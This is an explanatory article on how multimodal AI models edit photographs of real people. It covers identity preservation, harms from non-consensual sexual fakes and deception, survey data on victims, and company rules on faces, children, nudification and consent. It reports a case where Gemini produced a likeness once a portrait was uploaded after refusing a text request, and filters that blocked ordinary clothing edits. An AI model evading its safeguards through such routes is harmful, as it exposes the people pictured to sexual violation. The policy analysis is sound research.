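# Restrictions on editing photographs of real people in multimodal AI models

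## How an AI model edits a photograph of a person

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, here text and images. Many of these models can do instruction-based editing, in which the user supplies a photograph and a written request, such as "make it look like evening", and the model returns a changed photograph. People use this both to restore family photographs and to make sexual or deceptive fakes. Companies that offer it therefore refuse some edits to photographs of real people, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refused to edit any such photographs for part of 2022. Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has required safeguards against the sexual fakes.

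The mending and the faking depend on one ability, identity preservation: keeping a person recognisable as the same individual after an edit.

### One edit, step by step

Black Forest Labs describes how its editor works in some detail in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025). In one example, the researchers start with a photograph of a woman with an object covering part of her face. They instruct the model to remove the object, then to show her taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg, and finally to cover the street in snow. The woman and her clothes stay the same throughout.

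An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and can unpack them again, turns the photograph into a sequence of tokens, so the model doesn't work on pixels directly. Each token is a list of numbers representing a small patch of the picture. The instruction also becomes tokens. A third group of tokens represents the new picture and starts as random noise. The model processes all three groups together. To distinguish the two pictures, each picture token has a position code that contains its vertical and horizontal position within its own picture and an index, which is 0 for the new picture and 1 for the source photograph.

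The model learns during training how to turn noise into a picture. The developers mix a picture x with random noise ε in a proportion t, which gives z = (1 − t)x + tε. They then train the network to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise, at t = 1, and moves step by step in the opposite direction. The autoencoder then converts the result into pixels. Models of this type typically need 50 to 250 passes through the network for one picture. Batifol and colleagues used further training to reduce that number, and their model takes three to five seconds to generate a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

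The model carries the face from the source photograph into the edited image through attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. Each token computes a weight for every other token and takes in a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. A token that will become part of the woman's cheek can therefore draw on the tokens of her cheek in the source. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting photographs from such editing, describes this retrieval as continuing throughout generation.

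To produce a usable edit, a model has to draw on the source photograph without simply copying it. *Copying As Defense* (2026) reports two sets of experiments on this. In the first, the researchers cut the new picture's attention to the source, and the model still produced a plausible picture that followed the instruction. In the second, they forced all of that attention onto the source across more and more of the early layers, and the edit turned into a reproduction of the source. With an all-black source picture, the output shifted towards black.

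The other experiments, in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), show which features travel by each route. Blocking the path from the source to the instruction's tokens stopped colour and style from transferring. Blocking the direct path from the source to the new picture mostly preserved colour and style but destroyed human identity. When the researchers copied the instruction's tokens from one edit into another, colour and style transferred but identity did not. A person's face therefore passes from picture to picture without going through words, so the user doesn't have to name or describe the person.

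This account may not fully apply to the best-known commercial editors, because outsiders cannot make claims about their architecture, as *MIRAGE* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. OpenAI contrasts this with diffusion, which its earlier DALL·E generators used to clean up a whole noisy picture at once. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that GPT-4o does both, producing patches from top left to bottom right and then passing the rough picture to a diffusion model. With either design, the system takes the source photograph as input and produces a likeness of the person.

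Researchers use face-recognition software to measure how closely an edited face resembles the real person's. A recognition network turns each face into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is used as a similarity score. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tracks a score between 0 and 1 across a session of successive edits, comparing each result with separate reference photographs of the same celebrity. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) adds a threshold above which an output counts as a match. Researchers have to choose that threshold, and a face that the network matches may not be recognisable to the person's family.

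### Why one photograph is enough

Older methods required more work from the user. A face swap puts one person's face on a body in an existing picture, so the user first has to find a picture of the right scene. Inpainting fills in a region that the user marks by hand. *Mind the RefGAP* (2026) lists face swapping, head swapping, virtual try-on and background replacement as tasks for editors that take a reference picture as input.

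Putting a particular person into an entirely new picture used to require fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the desired output. One form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), produces a small add-on file that changes only some of the model's weights. People can make this file with a few images and a home computer, and share it separately from the model. Some people used LoRA to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, cites a count of 35,000 model variants on public hosting platforms that could generate non-consensual images of individuals.

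*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, reports that each such variant needed as few as 20 photographs of the person. That many are easy to find for an actor but harder to find for someone with a private account and one profile picture. The same paper describes newer commercial services that need only one uploaded photograph and a click.

Fine-tuning stores one person's appearance in the model's weights and has to be repeated for each new person. Batifol and colleagues instead trained their model on millions of pairs of related pictures, each with an instruction linking the two, so that it learned the general relation between a source and an edited version. The model gets a particular person's appearance from the source tokens in each request. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes similar training, which covered how images relate both to language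 and "to each other".

In the blog post *Introducing 4o image generation*, Willison gave the model one selfie and asked it to add a bear. The model garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and gave him a second visible earbud, but he judged the face to be very clearly his.

### One family portrait

An AI model can make two kinds of edit to a photograph of a person. A within-scene edit changes part of the picture and leaves the setting in place, while a new-scene edit keeps the people and generates everything around them. Suppose a family scans a 1985 portrait of two parents and their grown-up son. Repairing a crease across the father's face, correcting colours that have turned orange and removing a stranger from the edge of the frame are all within-scene edits. Placing the parents on the beach where they spent their honeymoon is a new-scene edit. Grebe and colleagues call within-scene edits "closed-frame"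 and new-scene edits "open-frame".

Even repairing a creased photograph involves invention, because the scan doesn't show the strip of face under the crease and the model has to generate one that fits the rest. Checking the result requires an undamaged original, which a family with only the creased print doesn't have. Researchers can check such repairs by damaging a clean photograph themselves and comparing the repaired face with the original, as in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*.

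Someone else with the same scan could ask the model to show the father in handcuffs or the mother without clothes. Using AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexualised one is called nudification. The model generates a body, just as it generated the missing strip of the father's face, and joins it to the person's real face. Nudification can leave the room, pose and lighting unchanged, which makes it a within-scene edit, like removing the stranger. A rule that allowed small changes but forbade new scenes would therefore permit nudification while blocking the honeymoon beach edit.

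A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can check every editing request and refuse it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run the model outside the developer's control, and Grebe and colleagues note that people who do so can edit without moderation or watermarks.

Their own test suggests how capable open-weight editors have become. Half of its 300 tasks keep the person in the original scene and half move them to a new one, and two thirds of the tasks ask for defamatory or graphically violent pictures. An edit failed if it missed the request, lost the person's identity or had visible flaws that made it unconvincing. On unprotected photographs, human raters passed 89% of each kind of edit by FLUX.2, a model with 32 billion parameters. For the smaller FIBO-Edit, they passed 86% of edits within the original scene and 59% of those in a new one, so moving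 a person to a new setting is still harder for some models. The people in the test pictures were AI-generated, to spare real people, so no rater knew the faces, and friends and relatives would judge edits of a real person more strictly.

### Sexual violation, deception and unpermitted use

An edited photograph can wrong people in three ways, and any one of them can occur without the others.

A nudified picture sexually violates the person shown even if nobody believes it is real. Printing "made with AI" across it doesn't prevent this, because others can still look at that person's face on a naked body.

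Deception also harms viewers. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that falsely appears authentic. The person in it may have agreed to the deception, as when a candidate asks an aide to enlarge the crowd behind her. A deceptive picture also doesn't need to show a real person, since a model can generate a scene from scratch, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*.

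An edited picture can also use someone's likeness without permission, even if it is neither sexual nor misleading. A mattress advertisement, for example, could show a stranger's face and openly label the image as AI-made. Grebe and colleagues argue that consent applies to individual images, and that an instruction that seems harmless can do harm when a user applies it to a particular person. Adding a glass of wine to a photograph is usually an ordinary request, but it could harm the person shown if they are a recovering alcoholic.

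The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Labeling pictures as AI-made can help only against deception. Asking for the consent of the person pictured does not protect viewers whom that person is willing to mislead.

### From a ban on faces to editing in every chat assistant

OpenAI met these problems early with DALL·E 2, a model that made pictures from descriptions and could also edit uploaded ones. The company began showing it to a small group in the spring of 2022. In June, it began letting testers share realistic faces, provided that the people did not exist, as Vice reported in *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote "we reject image uploads containing realistic faces", citing the risk of deceptive content. The ban also applied to users' photographs of themselves.

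OpenAI lifted its ban on editing faces in DALL-E 2 in September 2022. In a message to users, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), it wrote that many of them missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos. It also mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who had used the tool to help patients picture their results. That use predates the ban, since an earlier test version had allowed face editing until OpenAI removed the feature for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*. When it lifted the ban, OpenAI said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent requests, with fewer false alarms.

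Users still needed the consent of anyone in a photograph they uploaded, though PetaPixel found it unclear how OpenAI would enforce this. The doubt was fair, because software that can detect a realistic face in a picture cannot determine whether that person has consented.

Strong photo editing reached general chat assistants in 2025. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in March with GPT-4o, warning in the system card addendum that without safety controls the model could "alter photographs in ways that could be detrimental to the people depicted". Google brought image editing to its Gemini app the same year, and in August it released a new editing model, Nano Banana, which it promoted for preserving likeness. Sharon and Brichtova (2025), in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, wrote that a picture of oneself or someone one knows well does not feel right when it is "close but not quite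 the same", and promised new outfits, professions and decades "all while still looking like you". Users had made more than 5 billion images with Nano Banana by 2 October, according to Marini (2025) in *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images*.

OpenAI answered in December with a new generator that could make precise edits to photographs, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Adds Realism to Its Powerful Image Generator* (2025). In April 2026 it released a version that reasons about the request before drawing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from 8 September, says the latest model keeps the subjects of reference photographs more recognisable across new settings and is better at changing only what the user asked for. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* also reported that the model preserves likeness much better than its predecessor, although the tests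 it describes involved a cat, a tattooed arm and a logo.

When OpenAI opened DALL·E to everyone in September 2022, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 2 million images a day. Four years later, the company reported more than 3 billion a week, roughly 200 times the 2022 rate, but did not say how many began as a photograph of a person.

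## Who is harmed by faked photographs, and how often

OpenAI's weekly total doesn't show how many pictures harmed someone, and people who make sexual fakes may never post them publicly. Most researchers therefore ask people whether anyone has made a sexual fake of them. Between 1% and 36% say yes, depending on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

### Adults

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports on a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed its online panels in mid-2023, using quotas to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 8.0% said that since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered their face or body without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way.

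That wording covers a picture that a former boyfriend pasted together by hand in Photoshop. When Umbach and colleagues asked specifically about deepfakes, only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a nude or sexual deepfake of them. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording.

A newer survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, covered only AI-generated abuse. Of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7% had experienced it since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The abuse included using AI to create or alter intimate images of someone, sharing such images, and threatening to release them. The difference between this 7% and the earlier survey's 8% does not show a fall, because the RMIT team left out alterations made without AI, added sharing and threats, and surveyed fewer countries.

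Both surveys cover respondents' entire adult lives, so neither can isolate what happened after chat assistants gained strong photo editing in 2025. Both also miss anyone who doesn't know that a fake of them exists.

Younger adults report more abuse than older adults. Umbach and colleagues asked about five kinds: taking a sexual image without permission, faking one, stealing one, threatening to share one and sharing one. About a third of people under 35 had experienced at least one, compared with 13.5% of people aged 65 and over, even though the older group has had far more adult years for it to happen. The rate was 38.5% among LGBTQ+ respondents and 20.5% among everyone else.

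### Teenagers

Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in October 2024. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% of the teenagers under 18 had been victims of a deepfake nude and that 10% personally knew a victim.

A year later, Thorn asked 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 whether, as far as they knew, anyone had ever used technology to make deepfake nudes of them. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that 4% said yes. In a sample of that size, the difference from the earlier 6% is about a dozen teenagers, so it could be chance. Both samples came from online panels that people choose to join. Thorn recruited the later sample through parents, and warns that children in restrictive or unsupportive homes may be less likely to take part.

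In the 2025 survey, 7% of teenagers said they had seen a deepfake nude of another young person, and a further 13% weren't sure whether they had.

*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in January 2025, three months after Thorn's first survey. Of these, 36.3% said that someone had made a naked AI image of them without permission, six times Thorn's figure. The survey also found that 55.3% had made at least one naked AI image, but this figure mostly reflects pictures that teenagers made of themselves, so it is not a count of abusers.

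Permission doesn't explain the 36.3%, though, and the survey's design gives reasons to distrust it. Steel's team showed the consent form and the questions to 9,098 parents, of whom 967 agreed. Of the 936 young people who took part, 264 gave an age outside the 13-to-17 range that the panel company was supposed to supply, and Steel excluded them. Answers used a five-point scale from "I have never done this" to doing it regularly, and every answer except "never" counted as a yes, so someone clicking at random would be counted as a victim four times out of five. Steel did remove respondents who rushed or answered in obvious patterns, and regards the results as a lower bound because the questions left out images that adults make of minors. Thorn's simple yes-or-no question still seems the safer guide, and its figure of 4% to 6% of American teenagers still represents a large number of people.

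### Children in other countries

UNICEF has better samples. With the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL, it surveyed about 1,000 children per country in households, aiming to represent each country's internet users aged 12 to 17. The researchers then multiplied each country's rate by its estimated number of such children. UNICEF's February 2026 statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* puts the total at 1.2 million or more children in 11 countries in one year.

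*Through Children's Eyes* (September 2026), from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, gives a figure of over 1.1 million children in nine countries. Both numbers come from the same project, so they can't be added together, and the lower one covers fewer countries. The researchers asked children how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me", and counted any answer other than "never".

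Interview surveys count a faked picture of a child only if the child knows about it and is willing to tell the interviewer. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries on its abuse figures because a higher rate may partly mean that children there recognise abuse more readily and feel freer to mention it.

News coverage has overstated the estimate. UNICEF put the figure at one child in 25 "in some countries". Six days later, Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) gave that rate for all 11 countries together.

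In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to get child abuse material taken offline. Hundreds of under-18s who did so said the imagery was fake or manipulated, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. Few children seek help, however. In UNICEF Innocenti's wider study of online sexual abuse across 21 countries, less than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. The IWF reports are therefore evidence that British children face this problem, but they can't be used to calculate how common it is.

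### Women, men and public figures

In surveys, men and boys report being victims more often than women and girls do. But when researchers search the web for sexual fakes of politicians, almost all the politicians they find depicted are women.

Three such searches cover elected politicians. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) then searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). In 2024, the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of sexual fakes of members of the US Congress across eleven websites, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

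| Source | People covered | Women or girls affected | Men or boys affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults in ten countries | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| RMIT survey, reported by Xinhua | Adults in three countries | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Thorn, 2025 survey | US teenagers aged 13–17 | 2% | 5% |
| Shultz | National parliamentarians in the EU | 138 people | 9 people |
| Shultz and colleagues | Members of the European Parliament | 46 people | 4 people |
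| American Sunlight Project, cited by Ding and colleagues | Members of the US Congress | 25 people | 1 person |

*Deepfake Nudes* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that one in ten boys aged 13 to 17 in Thorn's 2024 survey said they had been victims, which is consistent with the other surveys.

The European counts use a broad definition that includes politicians "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, which is how they reach 46 women, or one in six women MEPs. Shultz and colleagues found live manipulated images of eight MEPs, all women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament. Twenty-two MEPs appeared on what the researchers call gateway pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app. Searches for 37 MEPs still returned a page under their name, though the content might have been removed or never existed. One person can be in more than one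 of these groups. The broad count is a fair measure of exposure, but not of how many people appear in sexual fakes online.

Even so, the imbalance between women and men is too large for the definition to explain. Shultz estimates that women in national parliaments were 33 times as likely as men to be affected, after adjusting for age, migration background, prominence, political leaning and national law.

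The surveys and the searches probably catch different events. Fakes on pornography websites are posted for strangers, who seem to want pictures of women. Surveys also pick up pictures shared only among friends, some of them meant as jokes. One Australian man told Umbach and colleagues, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh". Across the five kinds of abuse, men were more likely than women to say they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny or flattering. Women more often reported fear, humiliation and depression. The RMIT team found the same split for AI-generated abuse, with women more often afraid for their safety. Counting incidents alone therefore understates women's share of the harm.

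The pattern also varies by country. In South Korea, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported at least one of the five kinds of abuse.

Shultz found that parliamentarians in more visible positions were at greater risk from faked photographs. A fake requires only one portrait, which they can hardly avoid publishing.

### Who makes the pictures

Umbach and colleagues asked victims who was responsible for their most significant experience. The perpetrator was a man in 56.6% of cases and a woman in 30.5%, and almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners. Women were more likely than men to name a current partner (23.6% vs. 15.2%), while men were more likely to name a colleague (4.4% vs. 1.5%).

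These shares combine all five kinds of abuse. Secretly filming someone undressed usually requires being near them, and a partner has the opportunity. Faking a picture requires only a photograph, so the share of strangers and distant acquaintances may well be higher among people who make fakes.

The children's figures have the same limitation, because UNICEF Innocenti left its question about AI out of its combined measure of abuse. For the other forms of abuse, children already knew the perpetrator in 57% of cases. In the nine countries where the researchers asked about the perpetrator's age, more than one case in four involved another child.

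In both of Thorn's surveys, 2% of respondents admitted to making a sexual fake. Education Week (2025) reports that 74% of the creators in the 2024 survey had targeted women, but with 1,200 respondents, that is about 18 of 24 people. In the 2025 survey, more girls (3%) than boys (1%) said they had made one, but the difference was again only a few people. Steel found that boys were more likely to nudify their peers. This evidence doesn't settle whether teenage creators are more often boys or girls.

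Teenagers may also conceal what they have done. In a 2023 Thorn survey, 11% of minors thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Rumour could account for some of the difference between that figure and what teenagers report about themselves, and many students at one school may know about the same boy.

The young creators in Thorn's first survey said they found their tools through app stores, search engines and social media. Victims can seldom tell which tool someone used, and the victim surveys don't record it. The surveys ask about "AI", "technology" or digital alteration, and Thorn and UNICEF group videos with photographs. These surveys therefore can't be used to calculate how many victims would not have been harmed if ChatGPT or Gemini had refused. Steel asked separately about nudification tools and general image generators and found more use of the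 nudification tools, but the general category includes both hosted and open-weight models.

### Harm when everyone knows the picture is fake

A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF's researchers that she had opened a picture on Instagram during a school break. It came from a fake profile, and someone had taken her head from a photograph and put it on another person's body. UNICEF Innocenti reports that the effects of such pictures can be as severe as those of real ones.

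*Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law* (Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning, 2024) sets out the legal argument for treating a faked sexual image as a wrong in itself. People have a right to sexual autonomy, meaning control over whether to take part in sexual activity, and this includes control over whether sexual images of them are made. Whoever makes a fake takes that decision away from the person shown and attacks their dignity by denying them respect. American scholars tend to speak instead of sexual privacy, the boundary around one's body and intimate life. None of these arguments depends on a viewer believing the image is real.

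Ding and colleagues note that the face-swapped pornography of the 2010s was less realistic than today's fakes but still did extreme harm to the people in it. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that 84% of teenagers surveyed in 2024 called deepfake nudes harmful, giving reasons such as emotional distress (30%) and damage to reputation (29%). Deepfake nudes can cause distress even if nobody believes they are real, though damage to reputation may depend on someone believing them.

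Education Week reports that 9% of young people in the same survey saw no harm in deepfakes, mainly because the images aren't real and do no physical injury. A more serious objection is that a picture nobody else sees may do no harm. Several people who wrote to Umbach and colleagues about real or altered images said they felt no effect because the images had never got out. The maker has still wronged them under the autonomy argument, but if only suffering counts, a fake that stays on one man's phone harms nobody until someone finds it.

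The disagreement matters for editing restrictions because a model refuses a request before anyone can know whether the user would have shared the result. There is a practical case for refusing however the disagreement is settled, because the user could share the picture at any time and the person shown could not prevent it.

Once victims know about an image, the effects can last for years. Rigotti and colleagues describe research in which victims divide their lives into before and after the abuse, and report lost work, the cost of getting help, isolation and withdrawal from the internet. Steel summarises earlier work on victims of AI-generated images who, when out in public, worried about who had seen the images. One young Brazilian woman in the UNICEF study spent years searching Twitter and Instagram every week for a sexual image that someone had of her, but never found it.

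Interviews like these describe the harm but don't measure how common it is. UNICEF's interviewers spoke to more than 100 young people, 90 of them women or girls, who were chosen because they had experienced abuse. Umbach and colleagues found that 61.4% of victims of any of the five kinds reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health, and that women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental harm. Their questionnaire had no "no impact" option, and many people reported no impact under "other". In the RMIT survey, which covered only AI-generated abuse, almost 87% of victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

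### Deception

Articles about deepfakes often report that sexual uses far outnumber deceptive ones. Rigotti and colleagues cite studies in which over 90% of deepfakes are sexual, and Thred's *Study reveals explicit deepfakes are rife among US teens* puts the current share at roughly 98%. These percentages come from counts of videos on public websites. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as pornography, many of them on sites that host little else. Such counts leave out still pictures, private messages and phone calls, and so miss most of the places where a fraudster would work. They therefore can't show how common sexual and deceptive uses of photo editors are relative to each other.

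Tallies of incidents have a different weakness, which is that one product can account for most of the cases. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was linked to most of the attacks.

The best-known frauds and political fakes used video or sound. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. Edited photographs are less useful in frauds like Arup's because they can't be used to impersonate someone in a live conversation. But fake stills have also been used in political campaigns. In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video containing apparently AI-made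 pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republican voters blamed for pandemic restrictions.

A still image is also enough for extortion. Thorn asked minors whether anyone had threatened to show a sexual image of them, "real or fake", to make them do something, and 4% said yes, but Thorn doesn't separate threats involving fake images from those involving real ones. A blackmailer with a fake can exploit the victim's fear that others will believe it, the humiliation of having them see it at all, or both.

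A real photograph can mislead people without being edited. A Mexican man told Umbach and colleagues that he lost a relationship because "it was implied that the photo was recent". Misleading claims about real photographs are a large part of researchers' case against the more alarming predictions about AI. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that people who want to mislead can already put a false caption on a real photograph for free, and that most of the public sees little misinformation because the demand for it comes from a small group. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that half had no deceptive purpose. They judged that the makers of the other half could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

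This is good evidence against the idea that fake pictures were swinging elections in 2024, but weaker evidence about deception aimed at private individuals. A political campaign could always pay someone to forge a photograph, but few people would have hired a forger to put a neighbour or a former partner in a compromising scene. An AI editor that needs only one photograph and a sentence of instructions removes that expense.

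## What the companies' rules forbid

Companies that offer photo editing publish rules about pictures of real people. The broadest rule bars every photograph that shows a person. Narrower ones protect particular people, such as children and politicians, or prohibit particular changes, such as undressing someone. Others forbid edits if the person pictured has not agreed to them or has objected in advance. OpenAI, Google and xAI each combine several of these rules, and OpenAI and Google have applied different ones in different products.

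An AI image editor may still carry out a request that the company's policy forbids. Users must accept the rules to use the service, and all three companies can restrict the accounts of people who break them.

### Keeping people out altogether

OpenAI's 2022 ban on uploading realistic faces to DALL·E is the clearest example of the broadest rule. To enforce it, the software only had to detect a face, not determine whose it was, what the user planned or whether anyone had agreed.

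Google had a similar rule in 2024 for pictures made from written descriptions. It had withdrawn Gemini's image generator after the model depicted historical figures, including the American founding fathers, as the wrong race. When Google released a new version, Dave Citron, a product director at Google, wrote that the generator would not support "photorealistic, identifiable individuals, depictions of minors" or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, MediaPost reported. A year later, Google was advertising Nano Banana's ability to keep a real person recognisable.

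Google now lets businesses that build on its models decide whether to apply the broadest rule, a ban on all people and faces. For Imagen, an image generator that it rents to developers, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three options: allow people of all ages, allow only adults (including celebrities), or allow no people or faces. The default is always one of the first two. A shop that uses the model to put sofas into pictures of empty living rooms could choose the third option without losing anything it needs.

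### Children and public figures

Google's age limit for photo editing applies to the user, not the person in the photograph. Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* states that "editing images isn't available to users under 18". The limit is slightly different for Workspace accounts, which schools and employers manage. In December 2025, Google (2025) let under-18s with these accounts generate pictures and refine them with follow-up requests, but not edit them directly or upload photographs. A 15-year-old therefore can't use Gemini to edit a classmate's photograph, whether to undress the classmate or to tidy up a yearbook portrait. An adult can still upload a photograph of a 15-year-old. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* prohibit pictures that "exploit or sexualize children", but don't rule out other edits of children.

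Google's rules on photographs of children vary by product and country. Its documentation for the video model Gemini Omni Flash excludes uploaded images containing minors in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Agentpedia's *Why Gemini Omni Flash Refuses Your Clips*. In the United States, users can let Gemini make new pictures from the faces in their Google Photos library, including those of their children, according to PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included*.

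Google's treatment of famous people is less clear. In 2025 a reporter asked Gemini for a picture of Donald Trump and got a refusal stating that Gemini cannot create images of recognisable people. When the reporter uploaded Trump's official portrait, Gemini quickly produced a recognisable picture of him, according to Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo*. Google's published guidelines for the app contain no rule about public figures, and a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour isn't a policy.

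Google gives developers a different default, which lets the model generate celebrities unless they change a setting called "ProminentPeople". But Google Cloud also lists a filter that detects photorealistic celebrities in a request or in the finished picture. Permission from the celebrity may not help. In Xerost's *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer with a licence from an artist reported that Omni Flash still rejected the artist's photographs.

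### Sexual and deceptive edits

xAI, which makes Grok and now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, has the most explicit wording on nudification. Its rules effective 14 August 2026 prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other change to a real person's image that shows them "in an intimate or sexual context" (SpaceXSI, 2026).

Apart from general clauses on privacy and on children, xAI's rules in January 2025 prohibited only "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". A user could have argued that a photograph of a colleague in a bikini isn't pornographic. That argument is much weaker under the newer wording. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI had meanwhile blocked Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

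OpenAI and Google refer to consent in their rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and, separately, any sexualisation of people under 18. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, bans content that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery". Google also bans sexually explicit content in general, so its policy rules out pornographic pictures even of adults who consent. SpaceXSI lists undressing people as a violation of privacy and makes no exception for consent, though a user might argue that a picture made with consent violates nobody's privacy.

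The three companies forbid the deceptive use of a person's likeness, whichever technique produces it, and none of their policies mentions face swaps. Google prohibits impersonating someone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so a labelled face swap would not break that rule. SpaceXSI forbids deceptive impersonation and also showing a person "in a defamatory manner" or "in a false light", a legal term for portraying someone in a misleading and highly offensive way. The edit that puts the father from the 1985 family portrait in handcuffs would break the SpaceXSI rule if it suggested a real arrest.

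Satire is a difficult case for rules like these, because cartoonists show politicians doing things they never did. Google's policy lets it make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. SpaceXSI's policy has no such clause, so a satirist would have to argue that an obvious joke doesn't put anyone in a false light.

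### Did Google tighten its rules in 2026?

Google released a new editing model, Nano Banana 2, in February 2026. According to *Mastering Nano Banana 2 Content Safety Mechanism*, by APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, the new model blocks most changes of clothing on people in photographs, though its predecessor partly allowed them. APIYI reports that it also blocks uploaded celebrity photographs.

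Google's own pages don't confirm this. The company last changed its prohibited-use policy 14 months before the model's release, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented even that revision as clearer language with no new rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), which covers Nano Banana 2, lists six kinds of content that Google tries to prevent, including sexual material and harassment. The list doesn't mention public figures or clothing. Google's help page for the app recommends the model for trying out hairstyles, placing oneself in different scenes and making memes.

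APIYI may still be right about what the model refuses. Google can make a filter stricter without rewriting a policy, and APIYI, as a reseller, sees many failed requests. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers complained that an earlier model had begun to block ordinary swimwear and nightgowns. But APIYI publishes no test results for outfit changes, and it has a commercial reason to blame Google for its customers' failed requests. At most, the evidence suggests that Google changed its filters, not that it wrote a new rule.

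If the filters did change, users had no rule about clothing to check. Someone could follow Google's written policies and still be refused an edit that shows a friend in a winter coat, even if the friend had agreed to it.

### Consent

OpenAI has the strictest consent rule. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated on 22 July 2025, it told users of ChatGPT and its video app Sora not to edit pictures of "any real individual without their explicit consent". The rule has no exception for small changes, private use or the dead. Read literally, it forbids repairing a crease in a photograph of a dead great-grandmother, who can't consent, or removing a stranger from the edge of a holiday picture without the stranger's consent.

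OpenAI presented that page as advice on complying with its general policies, which now use a narrower test. They prohibit using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". An edit breaks this rule only if the person hasn't agreed and the result could make viewers unsure what is real. The rule therefore allows the great-grandmother's repaired portrait and a picture of a friend riding a dragon.

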